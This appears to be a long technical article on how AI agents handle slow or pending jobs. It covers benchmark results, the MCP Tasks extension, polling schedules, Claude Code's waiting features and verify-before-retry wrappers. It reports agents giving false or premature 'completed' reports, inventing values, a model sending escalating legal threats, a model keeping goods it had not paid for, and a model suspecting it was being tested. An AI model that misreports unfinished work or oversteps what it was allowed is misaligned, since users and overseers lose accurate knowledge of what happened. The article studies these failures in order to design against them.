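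Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite error. It checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier daily with escalating legal threats. This resembles the early database read that misses a successful write, except that the agent never checked again. In another run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after noticing that the delivery email was dated later than its attempt to stock the machine.

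Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times but did not count how many runs contained either error. The agents acted on a false belief rather than reporting it to a user, though an agent that believes its goods have arrived would presumably say so if asked.

Recent models do much better on the benchmark's successor, which lasts a full simulated year and adds delayed or failed deliveries, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra started with $500 and finished with an average of $15,515, while Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Andon Labs, which made both versions of the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

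These balances suggest that current models can keep a machine stocked when deliveries are uncertain. They don't measure how often a model still mistakes an expected delivery for an actual one, because they also depend on prices, bargaining and honesty. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, kept goods it had not paid for.

A model may also recognize that it is in an experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th at running a vending machine for a year and suspected throughout that it was being tested, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. When a supplier went out of business, the model took this for a setup. A model that suspects that a delay is staged may be more careful than it would be with a real one, which is a possible weakness of every such experiment.

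### Tools that reply "wait"

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with tools that return their results late. Each of the 712 test cases gives the agent two or three separate tasks at once, and the agent makes one tool call per turn. The tool first returns only a message labeled "wait", which says that the function is still running, and the actual result arrives on a later turn. Meanwhile the agent can work on another task, but it should not continue the same one until the result arrives, because the steps within a task depend on each other.

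In one test case, the agent has to find Alpha Tech's ticker symbol, look up the share price, buy 20 shares and create a folder. A successful agent requested the symbol, worked on the folder while it waited, and received the symbol, ALPH, on its next turn. In a failed run, the agent guessed the symbol "ATGL" and immediately requested its price. If that symbol had belonged to another company, the agent could have bought the wrong shares.

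A run succeeds only if the agent makes the required calls for every task and leaves the simulated systems in the right state. GPT-4.1 had the best success rate, 38.06%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32.44%.

Handling several tasks at once is hard even when tools reply immediately, so these scores don't isolate the effect of delay. Shi and colleagues also published results for four open models with immediate replies. The success rates below combine the two-task and three-task cases, weighted by the number of cases in each.

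| Model | Immediate results | Delayed results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 31% |
| GLM-4-9B | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13% | 5% |

Delay more than halved the success rates of the three weaker models and cut the strongest model's by about a fifth. Shi and colleagues found declines among closed models too. But longer delays did not always lower success rates further. When results came two turns late, GPT-4.1 fell to 26.4%, while Qwen-Max rose from 25.6% to 30.8%. A difference of a few points between two models or two delays may therefore mean little.

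According to Shi and colleagues, the weaker models often continued a task before its result had returned, sometimes using invented values. Other runs failed because the agent forgot a task or used a tool meant for a different one. The researchers did not count how many failures each error caused, so the drop in the table can't be attributed to premature continuation alone.

#### An early "completed" in a correct run

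Shi and colleagues' example of a correct run ends with a premature completion report. The agent orders the 20 shares, is told only that the function is still running, and then replies "ALL COMPLETED". The folder exists by then, but the purchase is still pending.

The run counts as correct because the scoring software executes the agent's calls and compares the results with those of a reference solution. The agent sent the right order, so it gets the same passing score whether or not it waits another turn to confirm that the order went through.

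In an example of a failed run, the agent also writes "ALL COMPLETED" while a file rename is still pending. Shi and colleagues classify this run as an error because the agent ignored another task entirely, and they don't mention the pending rename.

All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best score of 38.06% is a poor guide to what current models can do. The scoring would have the same gap with any model.

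### Results from other agents

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on tasks where a main agent hands parts of the work to subagents and keeps working while they run. It compares two ways of returning the subagents' results. With asynchronous delivery, the main agent receives results one at a time as it works. With batched delivery, it receives them all together after every required subagent has stopped. The subagents run at the same time in both cases, but batched delivery removes most of the need to track which results are still outstanding.

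Nine agents attempted 200 tasks three times in each mode. On average they succeeded in 26.0% of runs with asynchronous delivery and 29.7% with batched delivery. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 42.3% to 38.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 18.3% to 12.3%.

All nine agents did worse with asynchronous delivery, by between 1.0 and 6.0 percentage points. If each agent had been equally likely to do better or worse, all nine would do worse only once in 512 times. The agents attempted the same tasks, so they are not fully independent tests, but the direction of the effect is fairly convincing. The effect is modest compared with the agents' failure rate, which was about 70% even when all the results arrived together.

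#### A final answer that cancels the work

Zeng and colleagues describe a scheduling task in which Qwen3.5 27B needed two sets of plans from its subagents. After receiving a report on validation, the main agent wrote its final answer while another subagent still had the second set. This ended the run and cancelled that subagent before it could deliver the plans. The final check found the second set missing, along with a file that should have recorded the decision. In the matching batched run, the agent received both sets and passed.

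The plans could never arrive because the final answer stopped the remaining work. The four-minute job in the earlier example, by contrast, could still succeed after a hasty report. Whether an early report later becomes true can therefore depend on what the harness does with unfinished work when a run ends.

In another task, agents had to recover database records from an encrypted log. With asynchronous delivery, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 each opened the database before any subagent had reported and before decoding the log. They then filled in records with assumed values, and one value came out as 100 instead of 150. Both succeeded with batched delivery. The agents were wrong to act before a reply, but their main mistake was skipping the original evidence, because the subagents' reports did not contain the full answer in either mode.

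Zeng and colleagues caution that neither example proves asynchronous delivery caused the failure, because the subagents ran separately in each mode and could produce different results.

#### Why stopping too early scores zero

Besides task success, Zeng and colleagues score how the main agent responds to one chosen result in each task. Half of this score covers the outcome, and half covers the agent's process, such as whether it makes the necessary changes, preserves valid work, avoids forbidden changes and checks the revision.

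In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added new requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never checked the revised text. The criterion for forbidden changes didn't apply to this task, so the agent met two of three process criteria and its process score was 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements, so its outcome score was 1. The total was 100 × (2/3 + 1) / 2, or 83.3. The agent would not have earned the missing points by saying it had checked the proposal.

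If the agent ends the run before the chosen result arrives, it scores zero for that task, even though it had no chance to respond to it. If the researchers left such runs out, an agent could raise its average by quitting before difficult results arrived.

The average combines two different faults. An agent that averages 60 on 150 tasks and scores zero on the other 50 because it stops too early gets the same overall score as an agent that receives every result and averages 45. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit but don't say how much each fault lowers each agent's score.

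The agents' overall scores ranged from 19.2 to 45.1. The scenario closest to a pending effect gives the main agent a partial result before the complete one and tests whether it treats the partial result as provisional. Agents averaged 21.3 in this scenario, and the best scored 31.2.

Zeng and colleagues also instructed three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan whenever a result arrived. This raised their overall scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. They do not report whether the agents followed the instruction, so the instruction may not have changed the agents' behavior, or the new plans may have contained the same errors.

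### Waiting for an event that may never come

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can watch for an event, using 100 tasks in ten imitation web applications. In one task, the agent has to watch a share price and tell the user when it reaches $500. The applications change on a schedule that the agent can't speed up, and each task normally lasts up to 10 minutes. The agent opens a contact form to signal that it has finished.

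In 20 of the tasks, the condition is never met, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end. In 38 others, the agent only has to watch, and it succeeds if it opens the form any time after the event. Maldaner and colleagues drew the event times evenly from 10 to 600 seconds, so an agent that always opened the form after 570 seconds would pass about 95% of these 38 tasks without looking at the page. It would fail all 20 tasks in which the condition is never met.

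#### Sleep and wait_for

Maldaner and colleagues gave each model one of two tools for waiting. The "sleep" tool pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds. The "wait_for" tool takes a time limit and a condition written in plain words. It saves the text of the page and compares it with the current text about once a second. When something new appears, a language model checks whether the change meets the condition. The agent resumes when the model determines that it does or when the time runs out.

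The researchers first ran GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, on the 10-minute tasks, then stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes.

| GPT-5.4 | sleep, 10 min | wait_for, 10 min | sleep, 40 min | wait_for, 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed (of 100) | 68 | 75 | 56 | 69 |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time (seconds) | 42.3 | 51.7 | 38.9 | 54.8 |

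The cost difference comes mostly from how the agents used `sleep`. They usually paused for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all, and each new look at the page required another model call. With `wait_for`, the median cost only about doubled when the tasks became four times as long.

Although wait_for cost less, GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds longer to react with it at 40 minutes, a delay that would rarely matter for a deployment or a backup. On the 10-minute tasks that required it to act during the wait, such as opening each conversation to look for an attachment, it passed 50% with wait_for and 60% with sleep.

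The seven-task difference at 10 minutes could easily be chance. The 13-task difference at 40 minutes is stronger evidence, but it comes from one model. Two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5 9B, passed nearly the same number of 10-minute tasks with either tool.

#### Giving up without claiming success

GPT-5.4 was still watching at the end of 19 of the 20 tasks in which the condition was never met when it used wait_for, but only 14 when it used sleep. In the logs, it sometimes stopped even though it recognized that nothing had happened. In one final message, it wrote that it "did not find any conversation where Diana Miller @mentioned you". When the researchers stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, most failures with sleep came from stopping before the event.

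The agent stopped waiting too soon, but its message about Diana Miller was accurate. The agent did not claim that the event had occurred, so the message would not have misled the user.

Stopping early can also produce a wrong answer. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) asked models to find faults in a running system from its logs. One Qwen model was right in 21 of 34 tasks when it answered after reading the whole log. When it could answer after any part of the log, it read 59% of it on average and was right in only 16 tasks. The sample is small, and a second model got only one fewer task right when it could answer early.

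#### Tasks that depend on time

Gaia2, a benchmark with 1,120 scenarios in simulated smartphone apps, also lets time pass independently of the agent. A small group of the scenarios tests whether agents can respond to time and events. Maldaner and colleagues report that GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, passed 42.1% of all the scenarios but none of the time-dependent ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the time-dependent scenarios, passing 8.5% of them.

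These figures suggest that models from 2025 had particular trouble acting at the right moment. They are weaker evidence about premature reports, because an agent could also fail by acting too late or missing the event. Gaia2 also notifies agents of events and often states the timing in the request, so its tasks differ from jobs of unknown duration.

### What the scores leave out

These benchmarks mostly score an agent's actions or the final state of the system. They rarely test whether the agent's final message was true at the time of writing.

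| Benchmark | What the main score measures | Effect of a premature "done" |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Money at the end of the year | Costs money only if the agent acts on the mistake |
| AsyncTool | Tool calls and the state they produce | None, if the agent has already made the right calls |
| Async-RBench | Final files and evidence from the run | The task fails if a required result is missing |
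| SentinelBench | When the agent stops, or the state of the database | The task fails if the agent stops before the event |

Async-RBench and SentinelBench penalize many early stops, regardless of what the agent tells the user. The progress labels on τ²-bench test an agent's claims, but not on slow jobs.

Whether an agent passes SentinelBench depends on when it stops, not on what it reports. Suppose two agents watch for a share price that reaches its target after eight minutes, and both stop after five. One reports that the price has reached the target, and the other reports that it hasn't yet. Both fail, although only the first has misled the user. If both had stopped after nine minutes with the same messages, both would have passed, although the second message would be false.

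Researchers could measure this error without building a new benchmark. SentinelBench already saves each agent's output, the time of the event and the time the agent stopped. Someone would only have to compare the claims in the final messages with those times.

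## How can tools tell an agent that work is still running, and bring it back when it ends?

A tool that replies before its work finishes can return a job handle and a way to use it. Designs differ mainly in what waits for the job to end, which can be the model, the harness, or an outside service that calls the agent back.

### Splitting one slow tool into three

The simplest design replaces a slow tool with three quick ones. The first starts the job and returns a handle, the second takes the handle and returns the job's status, and the third returns the result once it is ready.

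Bansal and Chang (2025) describe this pattern in *Tasks* and argue against relying on it. *Tasks*, also known as SEP-1686, is a proposal to change the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. They call polling by the model "both unnecessarily expensive and inconsistent", because every check needs another model call and only the prompt makes the model check at all. The harness can't easily take over the polling, because each developer may name and divide the tools differently.

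Bansal and Chang draw on problems at Amazon and its customers. One team that automated code migrations found that the model made up job names if it had not listed the jobs first. In another case, developers had split a research tool into "create" and "get". The agent sometimes called "get" once, said it was "waiting" and ended its turn. It then could not continue until the user wrote again. Adding a "wait" tool avoided this but kept the model from doing anything else while it waited. Bansal and Chang don't say how often these failures occurred.

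A developer can also use a single tool that polls the job itself and replies only when the job ends, so the agent never sees a pending state. But a call that lasts for hours is likely to hit a time limit, and if the connection drops, the result may be lost.

### How the MCP Tasks extension works

MCP lets the harness do the polling in a standard way. An MCP server provides the tools, and a client in the harness calls them. Suppose a user asks an agent to run a test suite that takes 20 minutes.

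A client opts in to the Tasks extension by stating, with each call, that it supports it. FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, describes this as consent to receive a task rather than a request for one. The server then chooses for each call whether to return an ordinary result or a task. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification, the server must never return a task to a client that hasn't opted in, and must return an error if it can't do the work without one. This prevents older clients from mistaking a task handle for a result.

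**Task handle.** For the test suite, the server replies with a result of type "task", which contains a task ID, a status, a retention time and usually a suggested polling interval. The server must not send this reply until a status query for that ID would succeed. If it stores tasks in an eventually consistent database, it must wait until the new task is visible before replying. A "not found" response therefore never means that the client asked too soon.

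**Polling.** The client sends the ID in a request called tasks/get and receives one of five statuses.

| Status | Meaning | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|
| working | The server is processing the call | No |
| input_required | The server needs an answer before it can continue | No |
| completed | The call has returned a result, which may be an error from the tool | Yes |
| failed | A protocol error ended the call | Yes |
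| cancelled | The server cancelled the call before it completed | Yes |

When the status is "completed", the same reply contains whatever a synchronous call would have returned.

Every reply to tasks/get has the result type "complete", even when the task's status is "working", because the type describes the reply and not the task. This could confuse a model that reads the raw reply, so a harness should pass on the status and leave out the type.

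The server may delete a task when its retention time, counted from the task's creation, runs out. If the retention time is an hour and a job takes 50 minutes, the client has ten minutes to collect the result. The server may also mark an expired task as failed before deleting it, so a status of "failed" or "not found" on an expired task is poor evidence that the job itself failed.

**Input requests.** If the test suite needs permission to use a paid service, the status changes to "input_required" and the next reply to tasks/get includes the question. The client passes the question to the user or the model and sends the answer with tasks/update. The server may acknowledge the answer before the status changes, so the client may receive the same question on its next poll and should not ask the user twice. This status matters for reports because a job waiting for permission will not finish on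 its own.

**Cancellation.** A client can send tasks/cancel at any time. The server has to acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, so the task may still end as "completed". The specification lets the client stop tracking the task once it has sent the request, but then it can only tell the user that it asked for a cancellation. If the user needs to know whether the task stopped, the client has to keep polling.

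Servers can also send status changes to clients that subscribe, so that those clients don't need to poll. This is optional, and polling is the default.

### From the November 2025 version to the July 2026 extension

MCP first included tasks in its specification of November 25, 2025, as an experimental feature based on SEP-1686. A second proposal, SEP-2663, redesigned them and was accepted on May 15, 2026, according to FastMCP. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on July 28 that tasks had moved from the core specification into an extension.

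Model Context Protocol's SEP-2663 lists several faults in the experimental version of tasks. A client had to fetch the list of tools before it could tell which ones accepted tasks, which was "easy to get wrong". When a job needed input, the client had to make a request that stayed open until the job finished, although a main reason for having tasks was to avoid long-lived connections. Servers also had no safe way to list a client's tasks, because they could not always tell which tasks belonged to which caller.

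Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, compares the two versions. The main differences are these:

| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a call becomes a task | The client asks for it | The server, if the client has opted in |
| How the client gets the result | A separate request that blocks | In the reply to tasks/get |
| How the client answers a question | Over a connection that stays open | With tasks/update |
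| Listing tasks | Possible where supported | Removed |
| Reply to a cancellation | The task's current state | An acknowledgement only |

In Vaswani's demonstration, a tool that writes a report returns a handle with a suggested interval of one second between status checks, and the task is "completed" about 30 seconds after it is created. The harness could make all of those checks without calling the model.

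The two versions use incompatible messages, so developers who built on the first have to migrate. Support also varies between harnesses, according to *Tasks*, the Model Context Protocol's introductory guide. Many tools will probably keep returning job IDs as ordinary results for some time, so the model itself will have to wait for the jobs to finish.

### What "completed" leaves open

If a tool runs and returns an error, MCP requires the task's status to be "completed", with the error marked inside the result. The status "failed" is only for errors in the protocol itself. A harness that turns "completed" into "success" would therefore hide the tool's error from the model, so it needs to check the result's error flag as well as the status.

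The task may also cover only the first part of what the user wants. For example, suppose a tool that changes the image of a Kubernetes Deployment runs as an MCP task. The task is completed as soon as the tool returns "image updated", even though the rollout may not have begun.

When a tool starts a job in another system, the guide advises developers to mark the task complete only when that job finishes. The protocol can't enforce this, since it has no record of what the job was for. Even a developer who follows the advice has to decide when the job counts as complete. An email tool, for example, could mark its task complete when the provider accepts the message or when the recipient's server does.

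### When the first reply gets lost

A handle is useful only if the client receives it. If the connection drops before the server's reply arrives, the client has no ID to poll with, and the server may or may not have created the task. Sending the call again may start a second job, but not sending it may mean there is no job at all.

Bansal and Chang wanted to prevent this by having the client choose the ID. The client could then safely repeat the request, because if the first one had arrived, the server would recognize the ID and return an error, confirming that the task existed. Servers would have to store a table matching clients' IDs to their own, which Bansal and Chang considered a minor drawback.

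The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, published a month later, had the receiver choose the IDs instead, and the July 2026 extension does the same. Removing the task list made recovery even harder, because a client that has lost its handle can no longer search for the task. There was a good reason to remove the list, since doing so keeps users from seeing one another's tasks.

A developer can restore the missing protection against duplicate jobs within a single tool by having it accept a key chosen by the caller, such as an order number, and return the existing job whenever the key repeats. The harness should generate the key and save it before the first attempt, because a model might choose a different key for the retry.

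### When the status itself is out of date

Polling works only if the status eventually changes. In *Bug*, the forum post about Google's Antigravity, some commands that outlasted the harness's initial wait and moved to the background stayed at "RUNNING" permanently, even after they had finished. The fault was intermittent, and the user found no pattern in which commands it affected. The tool for reading the terminal also returned nothing, and the harness listed long-finished commands as running for more than six hours. The agent froze for 5 to 10 minutes at a time, several times in a session.

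Polling such a command less often would save money, but the agent would still never find out that it had ended. The agent needs a time limit after which it treats the outcome as unknown, as it does with a text message that stays at "sent".

MCP's task record includes the time of its last update, which can help a little in spotting a stuck task. If a task has been "working" for an hour and the record last changed 55 minutes ago, the task may be stuck. But a server may also leave the record unchanged until a long job ends, so an old update time is a reason to check other evidence and doesn't prove a fault. If the status still hasn't changed when the task's retention time ends, the client may treat the task as unusable.

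### Polling a 20-minute job with 30 turns

Harnesses often limit how many times the model can respond in a run. Suppose the limit is 30 turns and a job takes exactly 20 minutes. Starting the job uses one turn and the final report another, which leaves 28 for status checks. Each check includes the wait before it, and the model's response time is negligible.

With a fixed interval of d seconds, the agent needs 1,200/d checks, rounded up. With at most 28 checks, the shortest interval that works is 1,200/28, or about 43 seconds. With exponential polling, each wait is twice as long as the one before. If the first wait is 5 seconds, n checks cover 5 × (2^n − 1) seconds. Seven checks cover 635 seconds and eight cover 1,275, so the agent needs eight.

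| Polling schedule | Checks needed | Turns used | When the agent learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 seconds | 240 | All 30 | Never: its last check is at 2 min 20 s |
| Every 30 seconds | 40 | All 30 | Never: its last check is at 14 min |
| Every 60 seconds | 20 | 22 | 20 min |
| Doubling from 5 seconds | 8 | 10 | 21 min 15 s |
| Doubling from 5 seconds, up to 60 | 23 | 25 | 20 min 15 s |
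| The harness polls every 5 seconds | 240, none by the model | 2 | 20 min |

The 5-second interval appears in MCP's examples and is reasonable for a harness. A model that polled that often would use up its checks before an eighth of the job was done, and would have to write its final report without knowing the outcome. It also has to save its last turn for that report, or the user won't get one.

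Doubling the wait saves the most turns, but the agent can be slow to notice that the job has ended. If the job had finished just after the seventh check, at 10 min 35 s, the agent would not have found out for another 10 min 40 s. Limiting the wait to 60 seconds keeps the delay under a minute. This takes three more checks than a fixed 60-second interval, but the agent detects the end of a 10-second job at 15 seconds instead of 60.

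The long waits may also be impossible in practice. The eighth wait lasts 640 seconds, but Anthropic's *Tools reference* gives ten minutes as the default upper limit for a command in its coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code stops any command that starts with "sleep" when the command's time runs out.

Fewer turns also cost less. If the conversation is 30,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), 20 checks make the model process at least 600,000 tokens, although caching can make the repeated text cheaper. Short sleeps cost more than wait_for in SentinelBench for the same reason.

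### Who should wait

Based on the table, the harness is the better choice for polling because it can poll often with almost no overhead and doesn't rely on the model to check. SEP-2663 notes that a client can hide the polling and pass on only the final result. The call then looks synchronous to the model, which can't mistake an acceptance for an outcome because it never receives the acceptance.

If the harness hides the wait, the model can't do other work or talk to the user until the result arrives. The harness can instead give the model the handle, let it continue, and insert the result later. But then the model sees the pending state again, and could again describe the job as finished before it is. Hiding the wait seems safer for a job of a minute or two.

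Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* gives agents several tools, including one that returns a job ID immediately and another that blocks until a job finishes, then returns its output and exit code. The blocking tool also works on a job that has already finished, so a model that calls it late still finds out that the job ended.

When a job may outlast the session, neither the model nor the harness can be relied on to wait for it, but a callback can start a new session when the job ends. Anthropic says, for example, that its cloud tasks can start on a call from another program or an event on GitHub, and that they run even when the user's computer is off.

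The new session doesn't automatically include a record of what the agent promised in the old one. If a callback reports only that job 4817 has ended, an agent with no other information can't tell which user was waiting or what the job was supposed to achieve. Before the first session ends, the agent should save the job handle, the user's request and the postcondition. MCP calls for clients to store task IDs so that they can resume polling after a crash, but an ID alone would not include the request or the postcondition.

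Callbacks can also fail to arrive, as Twilio warns about its own. A check scheduled for some time after the expected end would catch a lost callback. If the callback and the check each start a session, the second session can see from the saved record that the first has already reported.

### What Claude Code keeps, resumes and drops

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows how much depends on the way an agent chooses to wait.

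When Claude Code moves a command to the background at its time limit, the model receives a message that the command "did not complete within its 120s timeout", with a task ID and the location of the output. This message clearly shows that the command is still pending. Claude Code stops some commands at the limit instead, including any that run Git.

How long a background command runs depends on where it was started. If the main conversation started it, it keeps running after the agent's final response. If a foreground subagent started it, it stops when that subagent responds, which is consistent with the Windows test in *RECEIPT* where a background program stopped within seconds. In the non-interactive mode that scripts use, background commands end shortly after the final result, so if an agent finishes such a run with "the build is running in the background", that statement soon becomes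 false.

For work that runs elsewhere, Claude Code has a tool called Monitor, which runs a small script in the background and wakes the model whenever the script prints a line. Anthropic (2026) introduced it so that the agent could watch a job without "a Bash sleep loop holding the turn open". The script has to print a line for failures too, because a monitor that looks only for "deployed" won't wake the model if the deployment fails.

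The agent can also schedule checks. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes a loop in which the model sets the delay before each check, from one minute to one hour. If the model neither schedules another check nor ends the loop, Claude Code wakes it once more about 20 minutes later. This extra wake-up guards against the failure in Bansal and Chang's example, where the agent said it was waiting and then stopped.

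These checks run only while Claude Code is open and idle. If the agent is busy for an hour, a check due every five minutes runs once afterwards, not twelve times. Closing and resuming the session affects each kind of waiting differently.

| Way of waiting | After the user closes and resumes the session |
|---|---|
| Background command or monitor | Not restored |
| Loop in which the model chooses the delay | Not restored |
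| Recurring check on a fixed schedule | Restored, unless it has passed its seven-day limit |
| One-time check | Restored, unless its time has passed |

Suppose a user asks Claude Code at 2:00 p.m. to check on some tests in 45 minutes, closes the terminal at 2:30 and resumes the session at 3:00. The time for the check has passed, so Claude Code drops it. The agent's earlier message that it would check at 2:45 is still in the conversation, but nothing will trigger the check. If the tests run on another machine, they may have finished normally without the agent looking at them.

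A user can avoid this by moving the whole session to the background, where it keeps running without a terminal. Claude Code offers this choice when someone tries to exit while work is still running. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, background sessions survive when the computer sleeps but stop when it shuts down. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* describes a feature that sends a session outside events, such as a message that a test pipeline has failed, but only while the session is open.

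The list of background sessions marks a session as completed when its task has finished. If the task was to open a pull request, the automated tests on it may still be running, so Anthropic advises users to check the color of the pull request's number for the result. Green means the checks have passed and no review is blocking the pull request. Yellow can mean the checks are still running or have failed, so the user has to open the pull request to find out which.

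## How can an agent check an effect that may not be visible yet?

An MCP task can end as "completed" before the rollout it triggered has begun, so an agent that has waited for the task may still have to check the effect by testing the postcondition. If the agent tests too early, the effect may still be in progress or not yet visible, so the check needs to allow "inconclusive" as well as yes and no.

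Mansoor and colleagues built such a check into a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools.

### Four ways a reply can mislead

The wrapper addresses four kinds of failure in which what the agent sees doesn't match what happened on the server, or in which a concurrent change gets in the way:

- **Timeout after dispatch**: the server has started or finished the action, but the agent stops waiting before the reply arrives
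- **Delayed visibility**: the action has worked, but a read still returns the old state
- **Partial success**: only some of the intended effects have happened, though the reply may report success
- **Stale conflict**: another process has changed the record since the agent last read it, so the action fails

This list doesn't include ordinary acceptance, where a server replies that it has queued a job. Nothing has gone wrong in that case, and the effect doesn't exist yet. The closest item on the list is delayed visibility, but there the effect has already happened.

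### Verify before retry

For each action, a developer writes a verifier, a read-only check that returns true, false or unknown. It can query a database, poll an interface, or have a language model interpret unstructured text. It returns unknown when the evidence doesn't settle whether the effect has happened, for example when it reads from a copy of the data that may be out of date.

The wrapper then follows these steps:

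1. Send the request with an idempotency key, which lets the server recognize a repeat.
2. If the reply reports success, return success. If it reports a definite failure, return failure.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, as with a timeout, wait briefly and run the verifier.
4. If the verifier returns true, return success. If it returns false, send the request again with the same key. If it returns unknown, start another round from step 2.
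5. When the rounds run out, return failure.

#### What an idempotency key does

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft standard, describes the key as a unique value that the client generates. If the same key arrives again after the first request has finished, the server should reply as though it had just completed the request. If the first request is still running, the server should return the code 409 (Conflict). A 409 is therefore good evidence that the work is pending, but a tool that treats every code beginning with 4 as a failure would report that it had failed. The payment company Adyen returns the message "request already processed or in progress", so the agent still has to find out whether the request has finished.

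An idempotency key can prevent a second effect without showing whether the first has occurred. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe saves its first response to each key and returns it for every repeat, even if that response was a server error. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes the same behavior, "even if the underlying state of the system has changed". If the first reply was "queued", a repeat an hour later could return "queued" even if the job has since failed. Stripe may also delete a key once it is 24 hours old, after which reusing the key starts a new request and could repeat the effect.

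Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time bucket. The wrapper reuses the key for its own retries, but a model that makes the call again later may get a new one. If the buckets last five minutes and the second call comes 20 seconds after the first, the two calls fall in different buckets 1 time in 15.

A model left to choose the key may choose the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed models a valid key and, in some versions, an extra key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered safely in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models chose correctly every time. Having the harness attach the key removes this source of error.

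### What the wrapper achieved

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulated environment with a small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer, activate the account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. They ran each task at three fault levels, with and without the wrapper, 25 times per combination, for 300 runs in total. At the high fault level, the probability was 35% for a timeout and 25% for delayed visibility.

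| Task and fault level | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Across all six settings, duplicates fell from 74 of 150 runs to 18. The direction is clear, although two of the six p-values for duplicates are slightly above 0.05. But the prompt told the baseline agent to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the experiment measures the improvement over an agent made careless by design.

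The retries may have added little. In a separate run of the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for the baseline.

#### Newer models already check

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tried a similar wrapper on four newer models in Limbo, a sandbox of six simulated services. The share of runs in which every required effect happened exactly once barely changed: it stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, and rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest model. The stronger models already read the state back after a timeout, so the wrapper added little.

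Checking worked well when the first request had already taken effect and only the reply was missing. In that case, frontier models created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the request took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, they created duplicates in 56% of runs. The agent checked, found nothing and sent the request again. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the request still created a duplicate. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of all runs with a duplicate.

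Li proves that checking cannot fully solve this problem without further information. Suppose a request without a key times out. It may have been lost, or it may take effect later, and until the effect becomes visible, every read returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must eventually resend it, so if the delay is long enough, it will also resend a request that is still on its way.

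A time limit on the request lets an agent distinguish a late effect from one that will never happen. If a request either takes effect within Δ seconds or never does, and reads lag by at most λ seconds, a read made at least Δ + λ seconds after the request will show whether it took effect.

### Three rules that fail for pending effects

The wrapper's steps suit calls that normally finish their work before returning, but three of its rules give the wrong result for a queued job or a deployment.

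| Rule | What happens with a pending effect | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A success reply ends the call | "Queued" can pass as success without a check | Treat the reply as an acceptance, save the job handle and run the verifier |
| "False" triggers a retry | A second job may start while the first is running | Retry only with a valid key, or after evidence that the first attempt has ended without an effect |
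| Running out of rounds returns failure | A job that will succeed counts as failed | Return "unknown", with the handle and the time of the last check |

The first rule matters most for premature completion reports, because the verifier never runs. A request can even return success without doing anything. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* says that retries across regions that reuse a key with different parameters may "return successfully without performing any further actions".

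Changing only the first rule could make matters worse. For example, the effect of the job with a median duration of 4 minutes and a 95% chance of success is still missing after 30 seconds in 92% of runs. If the verifier returned "false" in all of these, the wrapper would send a second request, even though the first job would still succeed in about 95% of them. Without a key, most of these runs would produce the effect twice.

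"False" must therefore mean that the effect is absent and can no longer occur. Liu and colleagues use a similar rule to decide when a retry is justified. They point out that a weak "not found" can mean that the request failed, that it is still running, or that it took effect but the read returned old data. An unprotected retry is safe only if the request failed.

The third rule turns a lack of evidence into a claim of failure. With only one round, a single "unknown" would be enough to produce that claim. The wrapper also hides intermediate states like "unknown" from the model, so the model can't tell its user that the outcome is still unresolved.

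### A $50 credit and a lagging copy

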